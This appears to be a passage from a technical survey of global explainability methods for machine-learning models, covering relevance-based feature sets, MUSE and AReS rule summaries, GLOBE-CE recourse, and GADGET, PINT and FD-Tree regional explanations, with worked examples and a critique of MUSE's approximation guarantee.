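Dependence between features can also make their interaction score negative. A variance cannot be negative, but the score also includes the covariance between the features' separate effects. In a model of Californian house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found a negative pairwise score for latitude and longitude, and interpreted it as a sign that the two features carry overlapping information. In the same model, median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with location.

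### A small set of features that fixes most predictions

A ranking does not show how many features someone needs to know to predict the model's decision. Two papers from 2026 address this with global probabilistic explanations. For a classifier f, a distribution of cases P and a set of features K, they define the relevance of K as

R(K) = Pr[f(x) = f(z)], with x drawn from P and z drawn from the cases that match x on K.

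A relevance of 0.9 means that two random cases with the same values on the feature set K get the same label 90 per cent of the time. The aim is to find the smallest K that reaches a required relevance, or the most relevant K with at most k features. The local version fixes x to one case and draws only z at random.

The global version is easier to compute than the local one, even though it covers every case. A local score can fall and then rise as K grows, so an algorithm that adds or removes one feature at a time can easily stop at the wrong set. For example, a model might approve all loan applicants except those who have a low income and no guarantor. If a fifth of applicants have a low income, half have a guarantor, and the two are independent, the model approves 90 per cent. For an approved applicant with a low income, the local score is the probability that a random applicant with the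 same values for the features in K gets the same decision. This is 0.9 when K is empty. It falls to 0.5 when income is added, because the model approves only half of those with low incomes, and rises to 1 when the guarantor is added too.

The global relevance in this example rises from 0.82 to 0.90 to 1, and it cannot fall under any distribution. Within a group of cases that match on K, the chance that two cases have the same label is the sum of the squared proportions of the labels, and dividing a group further cannot lower the average of that sum.

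Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove this in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. An algorithm can start with all features and keep removing the one that matters least while the relevance stays high enough. It follows that when the algorithm can remove no single feature, it cannot remove several together either. If P is a finite dataset, the algorithm takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard even for decision trees with independent features, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless the complexity classes P and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. However, the global set may not be unique or the smallest possible, and some models have exponentially many such sets.

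Finding a set close to the smallest also requires the features to be independent. The relevance is then supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one it contains. In the loan example, the guarantor adds 0.02 on its own and 0.10 once income is known. Bassan and colleagues show that for a fixed dataset, adding the best feature at each step gives a set whose size is within a constant factor of the minimum. The factor depends on the data and on how strongly the features reinforce one another. For the local problem, there is no bounded factor unless P = NP, even when the dataset contains a single case.

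Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a dataset covers only a tiny part of a large input space. They require independent features with a limited number of possible values, each with a probability above zero. If the two labels are −1 and 1, and F_K is the average label among cases that match on K, then

1 − R(K) = (1 − E[F_K(X)²]) / 2.

Since E[F_K(X)²] is the variance of F_K plus a constant, the most relevant set of k features is the one that jointly explains the most variance. The problem is therefore to find the group of k features with the largest Sobol index.

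The identity also explains why approximation is possible. Koriche and Bounia break the classifier into uncorrelated terms whose squared sizes add up to 1, a finer version of functional ANOVA. At most 100 terms can therefore have a squared size of 0.01 or more. Their algorithm queries the black box to find the large terms, discards features that contribute little to them, and tries every set of up to k remaining features. With high probability, the result is within a chosen error ε of the best set. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but exponential in k.

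They compared it with greedy selection, which adds one feature at a time. On an artificial problem where several features matter only in combination, their algorithm found the perfect set in all 40 runs. The greedy method got stuck in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed three or more features, because no single feature of the combination helps by itself, just as X₁ has no main effect. On nine real datasets the difference was small. The new algorithm reached the optimum in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, but the greedy method's largest shortfall in relevance was 0.018. For sets of five features on the datasets they timed, the greedy method took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes. The formal guarantee was also loose, since they set ε to 0.35 and the error of a two-label explanation never exceeds 0.5.

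The assumption that features are independent is the more serious restriction. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the best three features were whether the person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. Two random cases that match on all three get different labels 13.8 per cent of the time. But that figure was calculated by sampling each feature separately, so some of the cases are people who are both over 31 and under 25.

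## Two-level rule sets that describe each subspace separately

A doctor may want to compare patients who exercise with those who do not, but a surrogate tree may not split on exercise, and an importance score gives no conditions for either group. Lakkaraju and Caruana designed a surrogate called BETA for such questions in 2017. Lakkaraju and colleagues named the 2019 version MUSE, short for Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations.

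### Outer and inner rules

A two-level decision set R consists of M rules, and each rule is a triple (q, s, c). The outer condition q names the subspace, the inner condition s picks out some of the cases in it, and c is the label for those cases. Both conditions are predicates joined by "and", where a predicate is a single test such as "age ≥ 50". A rule applies to a case that meets both q and s. Rules with the same outer condition appear together, as in this invented explanation of the depression network:

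- If the patient does not exercise:
  - r₁: if the patient has insomnia, depressed
  - r₂: if the patient has had no earlier episode, healthy
- If the patient exercises:
  - r₃: if the patient has insomnia and has had an earlier episode, depressed
  - r₄: if the patient does not have insomnia, healthy

As in an ordinary decision set, agreement with the black box breaks ties, and patients whom no rule covers get a default label. The explanation has only one default, so these patients get the same label whether or not they exercise.

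A two-level rule set can be flattened into an ordinary one, with rules like "if the patient does not exercise and has insomnia, predict depression". Nesting helps readers find a group quickly and lets the algorithm restrict the features in the outer conditions without restricting those in the inner ones.

### Scoring the rules on ten patients

MUSE scores a rule set with eight measures. Ten invented patients are enough to compute them by hand.

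| Patient | Exercises | Insomnia | Earlier episode | Network's label | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | depressed | r₁ |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | depressed | r₁ |
| 3 | no | yes | no | depressed | r₁, r₂ |
| 4 | no | no | no | healthy | r₂ |
| 5 | no | no | no | healthy | r₂ |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | depressed | r₃ |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | healthy | none |
| 8 | yes | yes | no | healthy | none |
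| 9 | yes | no | no | healthy | r₄ |
| 10 | yes | no | yes | depressed | r₄ |

Disagreement is the number of cases to which a rule applies although the black box gives them another label, added up over the rules. With f for the black box,

disagreement(R) = Σᵢ |{x : x meets qᵢ and sᵢ, and f(x) ≠ cᵢ}|.

Rule r₂ is wrong about patient 3 and r₄ is wrong about patient 10, so disagreement is 2. The tie-breaker gives patient 3 the right label, because r₁ agrees with the network on all three of its patients and r₂ on only two of three. The default label, "healthy", is right for patients 7 and 8. The explanation therefore mislabels only patient 10, and its fidelity is 90 per cent. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe disagreement in words as the number of mislabelled cases, which would be 1 here, but their formula and proofs count each rule's errors separately.

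Rule overlap is the number of cases that two rules share, summed over all ordered pairs of different rules. Patient 3 counts twice, once for (r₁, r₂) and once for (r₂, r₁). Cover is the number of cases to which at least one rule applies, which is 8 here.

The other five measures describe how hard the explanation is to read:

- Size is the number of rules, 4.
- Width is the number of predicates in the longest single condition, outer or inner. The inner condition of r₃ has 2.
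- The number of predicates counts an outer condition again for every rule under it. The four rules contain 2, 2, 3 and 2, so the total is 9.
- The number of subspaces is the number of distinct outer conditions, 2.
- Feature overlap compares every distinct outer condition with every inner condition in the set and adds up the features they have in common. It is 0 because exercise appears only in the outer conditions. If r₄ also tested exercise, the formula would give 2, since it compares r₄ with both outer conditions and not only its own.

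### The objective and the search

MUSE chooses rules from two lists of candidates, Q for the outer conditions and S for the inner ones. Let N be the number of cases and W the width of the widest candidate. The objective has five terms:

g₁ = 2W|Q||S| − number of predicates
g₂ = W|Q||S| − feature overlap
g₃ = N(|Q||S|)² − rule overlap
g₄ = cover
g₅ = N|Q||S| − disagreement

The algorithm looks for the rule set that maximises λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ + λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅, where the λs are non-negative weights. Three constraints limit the rule set's size, its width and its number of subspaces. In the experiments the limits were 20 rules, 7 predicates per condition and 5 subspaces. The large constants keep each term from becoming negative, which the theory behind the search requires.

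The candidates come from Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations that occur often in data. It starts with single predicates that hold for at least a set share of cases, joins them into pairs, keeps the pairs that are frequent enough, and repeats this for longer combinations. This works because a combination can never be more frequent than any of its parts. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a threshold of 1 per cent, so every candidate describes at least about 330 of the 33,000 patients in the depression data, and a single outer condition in MUSE cannot describe a rarer group. The threshold applies to q and s separately, so a frequent q and a frequent s can still share few patients or none.

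Frequency is also a weak guide to which conditions matter. Zhang and Gionis (2020), in *Diverse Rule Sets*, point out that a frequent combination may consist of unrelated conditions that are each common, and that it may not help to tell the labels apart. Their method samples candidates that separate the labels and overlap little, whereas MUSE selects the useful candidates only later, during optimisation.

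If the user names exercise and smoking, Q is restricted to conditions on those two features. S does not change, but the penalty on feature overlap makes the search less likely to use exercise and smoking again in the inner rules. If the user names no features, Q and S are the same list.

To find a good rule set, MUSE uses an algorithm from Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009), in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*. With n candidate rules and k constraints, it works as follows:

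1. Start with the single rule that has the highest objective value.
2. Delete a rule if that multiplies the objective by at least 1 + δ/n⁴, where δ is a small positive number. Or add a rule and remove up to k others, if the result meets the constraints and brings the same improvement.
3. When no such step is left, store the rule set, take its rules out of the candidate list and begin again with the rest.
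4. After k + 1 rounds, return the best of the stored sets.

The extra rounds are necessary because adding a rule can lower the objective. Lee and colleagues show that one round gives a guarantee for objectives that never fall when a rule is added. Step 2 of the MUSE pseudocode mistakenly requires every exchange to remove at least one rule, so a search that starts with one rule could never hold two. Lee and colleagues also allow an exchange that removes nothing, and the MUSE experiments presumably did the same, since they produced explanations with many rules.

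To tune the weights, Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the data, start every weight at 100 and lower the weights one at a time. They stop when the rules cover less than 95 per cent of the cases set aside, when more than 5 per cent of those cases meet more than one rule, or when too many labels are wrong.

### Checking the guarantee

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the search finds a rule set whose objective value is at least 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ) of the optimum. For three constraints (k = 3), this is just under 0.19, which they round to 1/5. The underlying theorem requires matroid constraints and an objective that is non-negative and submodular, meaning that a rule adds no more value to a set than to any subset of it. The following check of the printed definitions against these requirements does not appear in any of the papers.

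Even if the theorem applies, its guarantee is weak, because an explanation with no rules already scores highly. The empty set has no predicates, no overlap and no disagreement, so every term except cover is at its maximum. Let Z be the sum of the four constants. With every weight set to 1, the empty set scores Z, and no rule set can score more than Z + N, since cover is at most N. The constant in g₅ alone is at least N, so Z ≥ N and the empty set scores at least half of the optimum, which is enough to satisfy a guarantee of 1/5.

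The numbers are lopsided in the example of the ten patients. Suppose Q contains the two conditions on exercise and S contains the eight conditions that involve insomnia, an earlier episode or both. Then |Q||S| = 16, W = 2 and N = 10.

| Term | Empty set | The four rules |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ (predicates) | 64 | 55 |
| g₂ (feature overlap) | 32 | 32 |
| g₃ (rule overlap) | 2,560 | 2,558 |
| g₄ (cover) | 0 | 8 |
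| g₅ (disagreement) | 160 | 158 |
| Total | 2,816 | 2,811 |

The empty set scores higher, and since no rule set can score above 2,826, it has at least 99.6 per cent of the optimum. With real data the empty set would normally score lower, because covering hundreds of patients easily outweighs the penalty for a few predicates. But the guarantee becomes even less informative. With 33,000 patients and 100 candidates in each list, the constant in g₃ is 3.3 trillion, while covering every patient adds only 33,000 to the total. Unequal weights do not help much, since the empty set in that example still scores half of the optimum as long as cover has at most 10,000 times the weight of disagreement.

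The constants also fail to keep every term positive. With two labels, the toy problem has 32 possible rules, which contain 80 predicates in total. That exceeds the constant of 64 in g₁, so g₁ can be negative. A larger constant would fix this but weaken the guarantee further. The later *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) also adds a constant "large enough" to keep its disagreement term from going negative. Zhang and Gionis avoid the problem with an objective that adds the quality of the rules to the distances between them. The empty set then scores zero, so their guarantee of half the optimum when choosing among given candidates rules it out.

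The constraint on the number of subspaces is not a matroid. In a matroid, if sets A and B are both allowed and B has more rules, then at least one rule from B can be added to A with the result still allowed. This is called the exchange property. Suppose the limit is two subspaces, A contains one rule under q₁ and one under q₂, and B contains three rules under q₃. Both sets are allowed and B is larger, but adding any of its rules to A would create a third subspace. The proof in the appendix covers the limit on size, which does have the exchange property, and states that the other two constraints behave in the same way. The limit on width does, because it only excludes certain candidates.

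The feature-overlap term can break submodularity when an outer condition appears more than once. For example, suppose rule set A contains one rule, which labels smokers as depressed if they do not exercise. Rule set B contains that rule and another, which labels patients who exercise as depressed if they have insomnia. Adding a rule that labels patients who exercise as depressed if they have had an earlier episode makes exercise an outer condition in A for the first time. The formula compares it with the inner condition of the smokers' rule, which also tests exercise, so feature overlap rises by 1. In B, exercise is already an outer condition, so feature overlap stays the same. The new rule therefore adds a smaller penalty to the larger set, whereas submodularity requires the added penalty to be at least as large there. If no patient who exercises has both insomnia and an earlier episode,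 the other four terms change equally in A and B, so the whole objective is not submodular.

Two of these faults are easy to repair. If feature overlap compares each outer condition only with the inner conditions under it, the term adds up over the rules and causes no trouble. The limit on subspaces disappears if the algorithm runs once for every permitted choice of outer conditions and keeps the best result. Exercise and smoking give eight possible outer conditions, so a limit of five would take 56 runs, but a Q with a thousand entries would take trillions. With only the size limit left, the formula gives a better fraction, just under 1/4, although the empty set still satisfies it. The quality of a MUSE explanation therefore depends on its measured fidelity and coverage, and on the tuning, which rejects weights that leave too many patients uncovered.

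### Fidelity results from 2017 and 2019

Lakkaraju and colleagues used three datasets in 2019. The bail data cover about 86,000 defendants in American courts between 1990 and 2009, labelled as released or locked up. The school data cover about 21,000 high-school students, who graduated on time, graduated late or dropped out. The third dataset is the depression data, and the detailed results are for a five-layer network trained on it. For the other datasets and model types, they report only that the results were similar.

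Three other methods served as baselines. Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS) is an earlier method that produces single-level decision sets, and Bayesian Decision Lists (BDL) produces ordered lists of rules. Both normally learn from true labels, but here they learned from the labels the network predicted. LIME-DS is a variant of LIME in which every local model is a decision set.

MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80 per cent with an average of 10 predicates per rule, while the rivals needed at least 20. The 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and Caruana reports about 85 per cent for BETA in the same comparison. When compared by number of rules, MUSE and IDS did about equally well. Ten predicates per rule are also a lot to read, compared with an average of 2.25 in the invented rules for the ten patients.

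The paper reports that rules covered 95 to 98 per cent of cases for both MUSE and IDS, with an overlap of 1 to 2 per cent. These figures partly reflect the tuning, which required both methods to cover at least 95 per cent of cases. IDS can cover far fewer cases in other conditions. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, trained it as a classifier on twelve datasets, and its rules covered only 35 per cent of test cases on average. The two results are not directly comparable, because the data and the candidate rules were different and IDS was learning true labels. But when coverage is this low, most predictions come from the default label, for which the explanation gives no reason. Antony and colleagues' method maximises coverage within fixed limits on the accuracy, width, number and overlap of the rules, and its average coverage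 was more than 2.5 times that of IDS.

Another experiment tested explanations for features chosen by a user, which Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated by picking features at random 100 times. IDS and BDL cannot take chosen features as input, so the researchers split the data by every combination of those features' values and ran each method separately on every part. At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22 per cent fewer rules than the IDS version and 38 per cent fewer than the BDL version, and its rules were 18 and 26 per cent shorter, respectively.

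MUSE probably needs fewer rules because it does not have to treat every combination of conditions separately. If the network's logic for patients who exercise is the same whether or not they smoke, MUSE needs only one outer condition, whereas IDS and BDL have to describe both groups. Where MUSE uses 20 rules, IDS uses about 26 and BDL about 32. The experiment supports choosing the subspaces and the inner rules together, though only in comparison with methods that the researchers had to adapt for the purpose. In the same paper, volunteers answered questions about the network more accurately with MUSE than with IDS or BDL.

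### The comparison is left to the reader

MUSE is meant to show how a model's logic differs between subspaces, but its objective does not measure these differences. Its five terms favour short rules that agree with the black box and do not overlap, so two subspaces with identical logic can score just as well as two with opposite logic. Readers have to compare the inner rules themselves to find the differences.

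This can be difficult even in the toy example. The clearest difference between the groups concerns patients who have insomnia but no earlier episode. The network labels patient 3, who does not exercise, as depressed, and patients 7 and 8, who exercise, as healthy. No rule covers patients 7 and 8, so half of this difference appears only through the default label. A fifth rule could state directly that, among patients who exercise, those with insomnia and no earlier episode are healthy. But the objective would score this rule no higher than any other accurate rule of the same length that covers two new patients without overlap.

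The inner rules may also use different features in each subspace. Suppose that one group's rules mention only insomnia and the other's only earlier episodes. Insomnia may still matter in the second group. If the two features are closely related, a rule on either may fit the labels equally well, and the algorithm may have chosen differently in each group for no important reason.

MUSE does not have to describe every group that a user wants to compare. If the user chooses exercise and smoking, the outer conditions can use only those features, but the search may leave out smokers who exercise if including them would lower the explanation's overall score. It may also use "exercises" and "smokes" as separate subspaces, so that some patients belong to both. A doctor who needs a strict comparison could fix the groups in advance and require rules on the same features in each, but the explanation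 would be longer, as it was in the separate runs of IDS and BDL.

### What each group would have to change

The same two-level structure can describe recourse, which is a change that would turn a model's unfavourable decision into a favourable one, such as paying off a loan before applying for another. Most methods look for recourse for one person at a time. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) introduced AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries) to summarise recourse for whole groups, so that people can check a model before anyone uses it.

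In AReS, a rule is a triple (q, c, c′). The outer condition q again names the group, c describes a person's current situation, and c′ describes their situation after the change. c and c′ must use the same features, and at least one value must differ. In one of the paper's credit examples, male foreign workers who have held an unskilled job for at most one year need a skilled job and at least four years in it, while unmarried women who do not own a house have to marry and own one. A bank that read such a rule might well decide not to use the model.

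The objective rewards cover, counted only among people with an unfavourable decision, and penalises three things:

- recourse that fails, meaning that the black box still gives the unfavourable label after the change
- the cost of the features that have to change
- the size of the changes, where moving to the next category or the next interval of a numerical feature counts as 1.

Experts can seldom put a number on how hard it is to change a feature, but they can often say which of two features is harder. AReS therefore takes such comparisons and fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people judge feature i harder to change than feature j is

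pᵢⱼ = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ),

and the fitted βs serve as costs. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju generated the comparisons at random, so the reported costs do not reflect anyone's real difficulties.

AReS uses the same search, kinds of constraints and construction with large constants as MUSE, so the empty set and the limit on subspaces cause the same problems. Rawal and Lakkaraju add a theorem that AReS gives wrong recourse to at most a share 1 − ρ of the people affected, where ρ is the fraction of the optimum that the search guarantees. With ρ just under 0.19, the theorem allows errors for 81 per cent of them. The derivation also sets the limit on rules to one and ignores every goal except correctness. With the actual limit of 20 rules, the same formula gives an uninformative bound of about 1,600 per cent.

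The measured results are better, but they vary by dataset and model. For a three-layer neural network, following the rules produced the desired decision for 99 per cent of affected people in the COMPAS data, 97 per cent in data on bail and 78 per cent in data on German loan applicants. For a random forest on the loan data, the figure was only 40 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the best rival method, which searches for recourse person by person. Accuracy levelled off at around 10 to 15 rules.

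Rawal and Lakkaraju also tested whether people could find a bias in a model they had built to require defendants who were not white to change twice as many features as white defendants. Of the participants who saw AReS summaries, 90 per cent noticed a bias and 70 per cent described it correctly. Of those who saw averages of individual recourses, 20 per cent noticed it and none described it correctly. This was an ideal case for AReS, because the model was itself a two-level recourse set and AReS recovered it exactly. For a biased neural network, 56 per cent described the bias correctly with AReS and 11 per cent with the averages. All of these models were biased, so the study could not measure how often people would see a bias in a fair one.

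### One direction, different distances

A recourse rule prescribes the same change for everyone it covers, so a change large enough to work for everyone is more than some people need. Suppose three rejected applicants would need to earn 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000 dollars more. An increase of 5,000 works for only two of them, while an increase of 20,000 works for all three but is far more than two of them need. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) fixes only the direction of the change and lets the distance vary. All three applicants are then advised to earn more, but each only by the amount they need, which averages 9,000 dollars.

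In general, a person with features x moves to

x + kδ,

where the vector δ is the same for the whole group and k is the smallest multiple that changes that person's decision. The algorithm samples many directions at random, all with the same cost, and keeps the one that changes the most decisions. It then tries up to a thousand values of k for each person. Several directions are possible too, and each new one should help people whom the earlier ones did not.

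Adding a vector makes obvious sense for income but not for a category such as account status. Software usually stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for the person's value. After adding kδ, GLOBE-CE takes the column with the largest number as the new value. If δ is largest in column m, a person in category i moves to m as soon as

k > 1 / (δₘ − δᵢ).

For three categories with δ = (0.1, 0.4, 0.9), people in the first category move to the third when k passes 1.25, and people in the second follow when k passes 2. Every direction therefore gives a series of if-then rules that take effect one by one. In the German loan data, changing the account status to a particular category was enough to reverse the decision for 81 per cent of rejected applicants, at a cost of 1. Adding rules about employment and having a telephone raised this to 94 per cent, at an average cost of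 1.12.

Ley and colleagues compared GLOBE-CE with AReS and with their own faster version of AReS. The table gives coverage and computing time for neural networks. Coverage here means the share of unfavourable decisions that the recourse changed. Default Credit and HELOC are two larger datasets about borrowers.

| Data | AReS | Fast AReS | GLOBE-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51%, 101 s | 64%, 32 s | 66%, 7 s |
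| German Credit | 73%, 2,712 s | 72%, 13 s | 85%, 2 s |
| Default Credit | 7%, 7,984 s | 99.8%, 37 s | 98.5%, 4 s |
| HELOC | 5%, 9,999 s | 52%, 109 s | 93%, 5 s |

AReS does worst on the two datasets with many numerical features, which it has to cut into intervals before Apriori can form conditions. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports from an earlier reimplementation that too few intervals lead to unrealistic recourse and too many make Apriori too slow. The faster version closes much of the gap in coverage, though its average cost on Default Credit is 4.2, against 1.3 for GLOBE-CE. The 51 per cent on COMPAS is also far below the 99 per cent that Rawal and Lakkaraju reported for a neural network. The two teams trained different networks and divided the data differently, so recourse figures for one model are little help in predicting those for another trained on the same records.

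Poor coverage or unnecessarily high recourse costs can make a model look biased between groups when it is not, or hide a bias that exists. If a method finds the lowest-cost recourse for men but a higher-cost one than necessary for women, the model looks unfair to women even if both groups are equally close to approval. GLOBE-CE gives every person's minimum cost along the chosen direction, so someone can compare the two groups' costs directly instead of reading two lists of rules. Another direction may give lower costs.

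Ley and colleagues tested this on a decision tree whose rules looked harsher for women, although recourse was harder for men. Most rejected women already met the demanding condition and needed only a change with a cost of 1, while most rejected men needed one with a cost of 2. Seven of the eight participants who saw AReS rules reported a bias, but none described it correctly. Seven of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's output, which includes the share of people each rule applies to, also reported a bias, and all seven described it correctly. With a second model, none of the AReS group and four of the GLOBE-CE group described the bias correctly. The groups were very small, but the tree also points to a difficulty with MUSE, which doesn't show how many patients each rule applies to. Two groups can have very different rules and almost the same outcomes if few people meet the conditions that differ.

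All these comparisons depend on how difficult each change is assumed to be. GLOBE-CE's experiments assign a difficulty of 1 to a new category and 1 to each tenth of a numerical feature's range, so getting a telephone counts as being as hard as finding a different kind of job. More realistic scores could reverse which group appears to have the easier path.

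## Splitting the data where feature effects change

MUSE describes each subspace separately, but its objective does not favour subspaces in which the model's logic differs. Several methods based on feature effects search directly for conditions that separate cases where a feature affects the output in one way from cases where it affects the output in another. The result is a small decision tree whose leaves are the subspaces. Instead of a prediction, as in a surrogate tree, each leaf has effect curves or importance scores calculated only from its own cases.

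### The shared algorithm

The methods grow their trees in much the same way as CART, but they compare effects instead of labels:

1. Compute each feature's effect for every case, for example as an ICE curve.
2. Measure how much these effects vary among the cases in a node. The first node is the whole dataset.
3. Try many conditions that would divide the node in two, such as "age ≤ 50", and measure the variation that remains inside each half.
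4. Keep the condition that leaves the least variation, then repeat the search in each half.
5. Stop at a maximum depth, at a minimum number of cases, or when another split would achieve too little. Some methods then prune the tree, removing splits that do not justify the extra leaves.

Let hⱼ(v, i) be the effect of feature j for case i when the feature takes the value v, and let h̄ⱼ(v, A) be the average of these effects over the cases in node A. The variation in the node is

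Rⱼ(A) = Σ_v Σ_{i in A} [hⱼ(v, i) − h̄ⱼ(v, A)]²,

where v runs over a grid of values. The algorithm chooses the split that minimises Rⱼ(left) + Rⱼ(right), added up over the features of interest.

Each ICE curve must have its own average subtracted before it can serve as hⱼ. In f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, the ICE curve of X₁ for one case is 3v·x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄. Two cases with the same x₂ but different x₄ can have parallel curves at different heights, and this difference in height would count as variation although X₁ has the same effect in both. Subtracting the averages removes it and, because X₁ averages zero, leaves 3v·x₂.

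The four features are again independent, with X₁ standard normal and X₂ equal to −1 or 1. The full effect of X₁ on a case's prediction is 3x₁x₂ and its pure effect is 0. The squared gap between them is 9x₁², which averages 9. Splitting on X₂ replaces the flat average curve of X₁ with a line of slope 3 in the half where X₂ = 1 and a line of slope −3 in the half where X₂ = −1. Within each half, every case has the same line, so the full and pure effects are equal and the gap is 0.

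A split on X₁ at zero would also reduce the gap, because X₁ varies less within each half, but it would leave a gap of 9(1 − 2/π), or about 3.3. The algorithm therefore splits on X₂. A greedy surrogate tree can miss this split because it compares outputs instead of effects.

### REPID and GADGET

REPID (2022) applies the algorithm to the centred ICE curves of one feature at a time. A doctor who runs it for age and again for sleep usually gets two different sets of subspaces, which makes it hard to describe any one group of patients as a whole. Because REPID uses ICE curves, it also relies on unrealistic cases when features depend on one another.

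Herbinger and colleagues developed GADGET to remove both restrictions. The user names two sets of features, which can overlap. S contains the features whose effects should become uniform within each subspace, and Z contains the features that may define the subspaces. REPID is the special case in which S is a single feature and Z is all the others.

Choosing Z gives the doctor the same control as naming features in MUSE. If Z contains only exercise and smoking, GADGET searches for changes in the network's logic along those two features. It also reports the share of the original variation removed by splitting on each one. If both shares are near zero, the effects of the features in S hardly depend on exercise or smoking.

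GADGET works with any measure of local effect that contains only the feature's main effect and its interactions. The main effect is the same for all cases, so subtracting the average removes it and leaves only interactions in Rⱼ. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if Z includes every feature that interacts with those in S, enough splits will bring the variation to zero. Within each final subspace, the joint effect of the features in S is then the sum of their separate curves.

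Three measures meet the requirement, and each leads to a different version of GADGET.

- The PDP version uses centred ICE curves.
- The ALE version measures how much the slopes vary among the cases in each interval of the feature's range.
- The Shapley version fits a smooth curve to the Shapley values of a feature and measures how far the values lie from it.

In the Shapley version, the slopes after a split depend on whether the algorithm recalculates the Shapley values, because each value compares a case with a reference population. In the running example, X₁ gets half of the interaction, or 1.5x₁x₂. If the algorithm splits on X₂ but keeps the old values, the slopes in the two halves are 1.5 and −1.5. The slopes become 3 and −3 only if it recalculates the values using the cases in each half. Recalculation is slow, but skipping it makes complex interactions hard to find, because each feature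 in a three-way interaction gets only a third of the effect.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the slope of one feature depended on up to three others. With an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, GADGET found the second level of splits in 87 to 93 per cent of 30 runs using PDP, ALE or recalculated Shapley values. With Shapley values that were not recalculated, it found them in 10 per cent. The ALE version often split the data too many times. Five subspaces were enough to describe the function, but it produced a median of seven for XGBoost and nine for a random forest.

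ALE performed better when features were strongly correlated. Another experiment varied the correlation between X₁ and X₃, where the effect of X₁ changed direction when X₃ crossed zero. Up to a correlation of 0.7, the ALE, Shapley and PDP versions all split on X₃ first in every run. At 0.9, with a neural network as the black box, the ALE version still chose X₃ in all 30 runs and the Shapley version in 29, but the PDP version chose it in only 21. The network had seen almost no cases with a low X₁ and a high X₃, and its outputs for such combinations distorted the PDP version's search.

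### Testing for interactions before splitting

With many features, putting all of them into S and Z is slow and can produce splits on features that only seem to interact. Herbinger and colleagues therefore propose a preliminary check called PINT, short for permutation-based interaction detection:

1. Shuffle the true outcomes among the cases, which breaks every link between features and outcome but keeps the links among the features.
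2. Train a new model on the shuffled data and compute Rⱼ for every feature.
3. Repeat this, for example 100 times, to see how much variation the learning method produces when there is nothing to learn.
4. Keep feature j only if its Rⱼ in the original model exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the shuffled values. With α = 0.05, it has to exceed about 95 per cent of them.

A test of PINT used data generated by X₁ + X₂ + X₃ − 2X₁X₂, where X₃ was almost a copy of X₂ and X₄ had no influence. PINT rejected X₃ and X₄ in every run and kept X₁ and X₂ in nearly all. Without PINT, GADGET also split on X₃, and sometimes on X₄. With PINT, the trees tended to be shallower but removed about as much of the variation in the effects of X₁ and X₂.

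PINT resembles a significance test, but Herbinger and colleagues call it a procedure because shuffling produces only one of many possible worlds without interactions. They prove that the probability of keeping a feature that does not truly interact is at most α + ε, where

ε = max over t > 0 of { Pr[Rⱼ(original) > t] − Pr[Rⱼ(shuffled) > t] }.

The extra term is zero when the learning method is no more likely to find a false interaction in the real data than in shuffled data. This condition is plausible in most cases, since a real signal gives the method something better to learn. It can fail when features depend strongly on one another and a false interaction is easier to learn than the true relationship. The chance of missing a real interaction goes to zero with more data if the method learns to predict a constant from shuffled outcomes and learns at least part of the interaction from the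 real ones.

PINT needs the training data and the learning method, so a regulator who can only query a finished model cannot use it. It also tests whether interactions are real in the data. If a model has learned a false interaction with X₃, its outputs depend on that interaction, and someone auditing the model would want to know. Leaving X₃ out of Z describes the process behind the data more accurately but the model less accurately.

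### FD-Trees

In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) developed a similar algorithm because PDPs, Shapley values and permutation importance often give three different rankings of the same model's features, with no ground truth for choosing between them. In a random forest that predicts bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second among ten features, Shapley values ranked it fourth, and PDPs gave it no importance.

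The rankings differ because the three methods credit features differently for interactions. The methods agree if the model is additive, so Laberge and colleagues use trees to look for regions where the model is nearly additive. They call these trees FD-Trees, after functional decomposition.

They measure "lack of additivity" in two main ways. One is the average squared difference between the model and the sum of its constant and main effects. In the running example, this is the average square of 3X₁X₂, which is 9. The other is the average squared difference between the pure and full effects, summed over all features. This is 18, because the interaction counts once for X₁ and once for X₂. Both measures fall to zero after a split on X₂. Laberge and colleagues show that the PDP version of GADGET also minimises a lack of additivity, so it is an FD-Tree too. One FD-Tree works for all features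 and all three explanation methods, whereas GADGET needs one tree for PDPs and another for Shapley values.

Smaller disagreement can be misleading, however. All three methods describe predictions relative to an average. In a small region the predictions differ less from their average, so all effects shrink, and so do the gaps between them. Even a tree with random splits reduces disagreement this way. Laberge and colleagues compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary CART trees fitted to the model's output, which make the effects as small as possible. They used 60 models, trained on six datasets, and trees of up to three levels. CART did produce the smallest effects, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement significantly more than either baseline, so their advantage cannot come from shrinkage alone.

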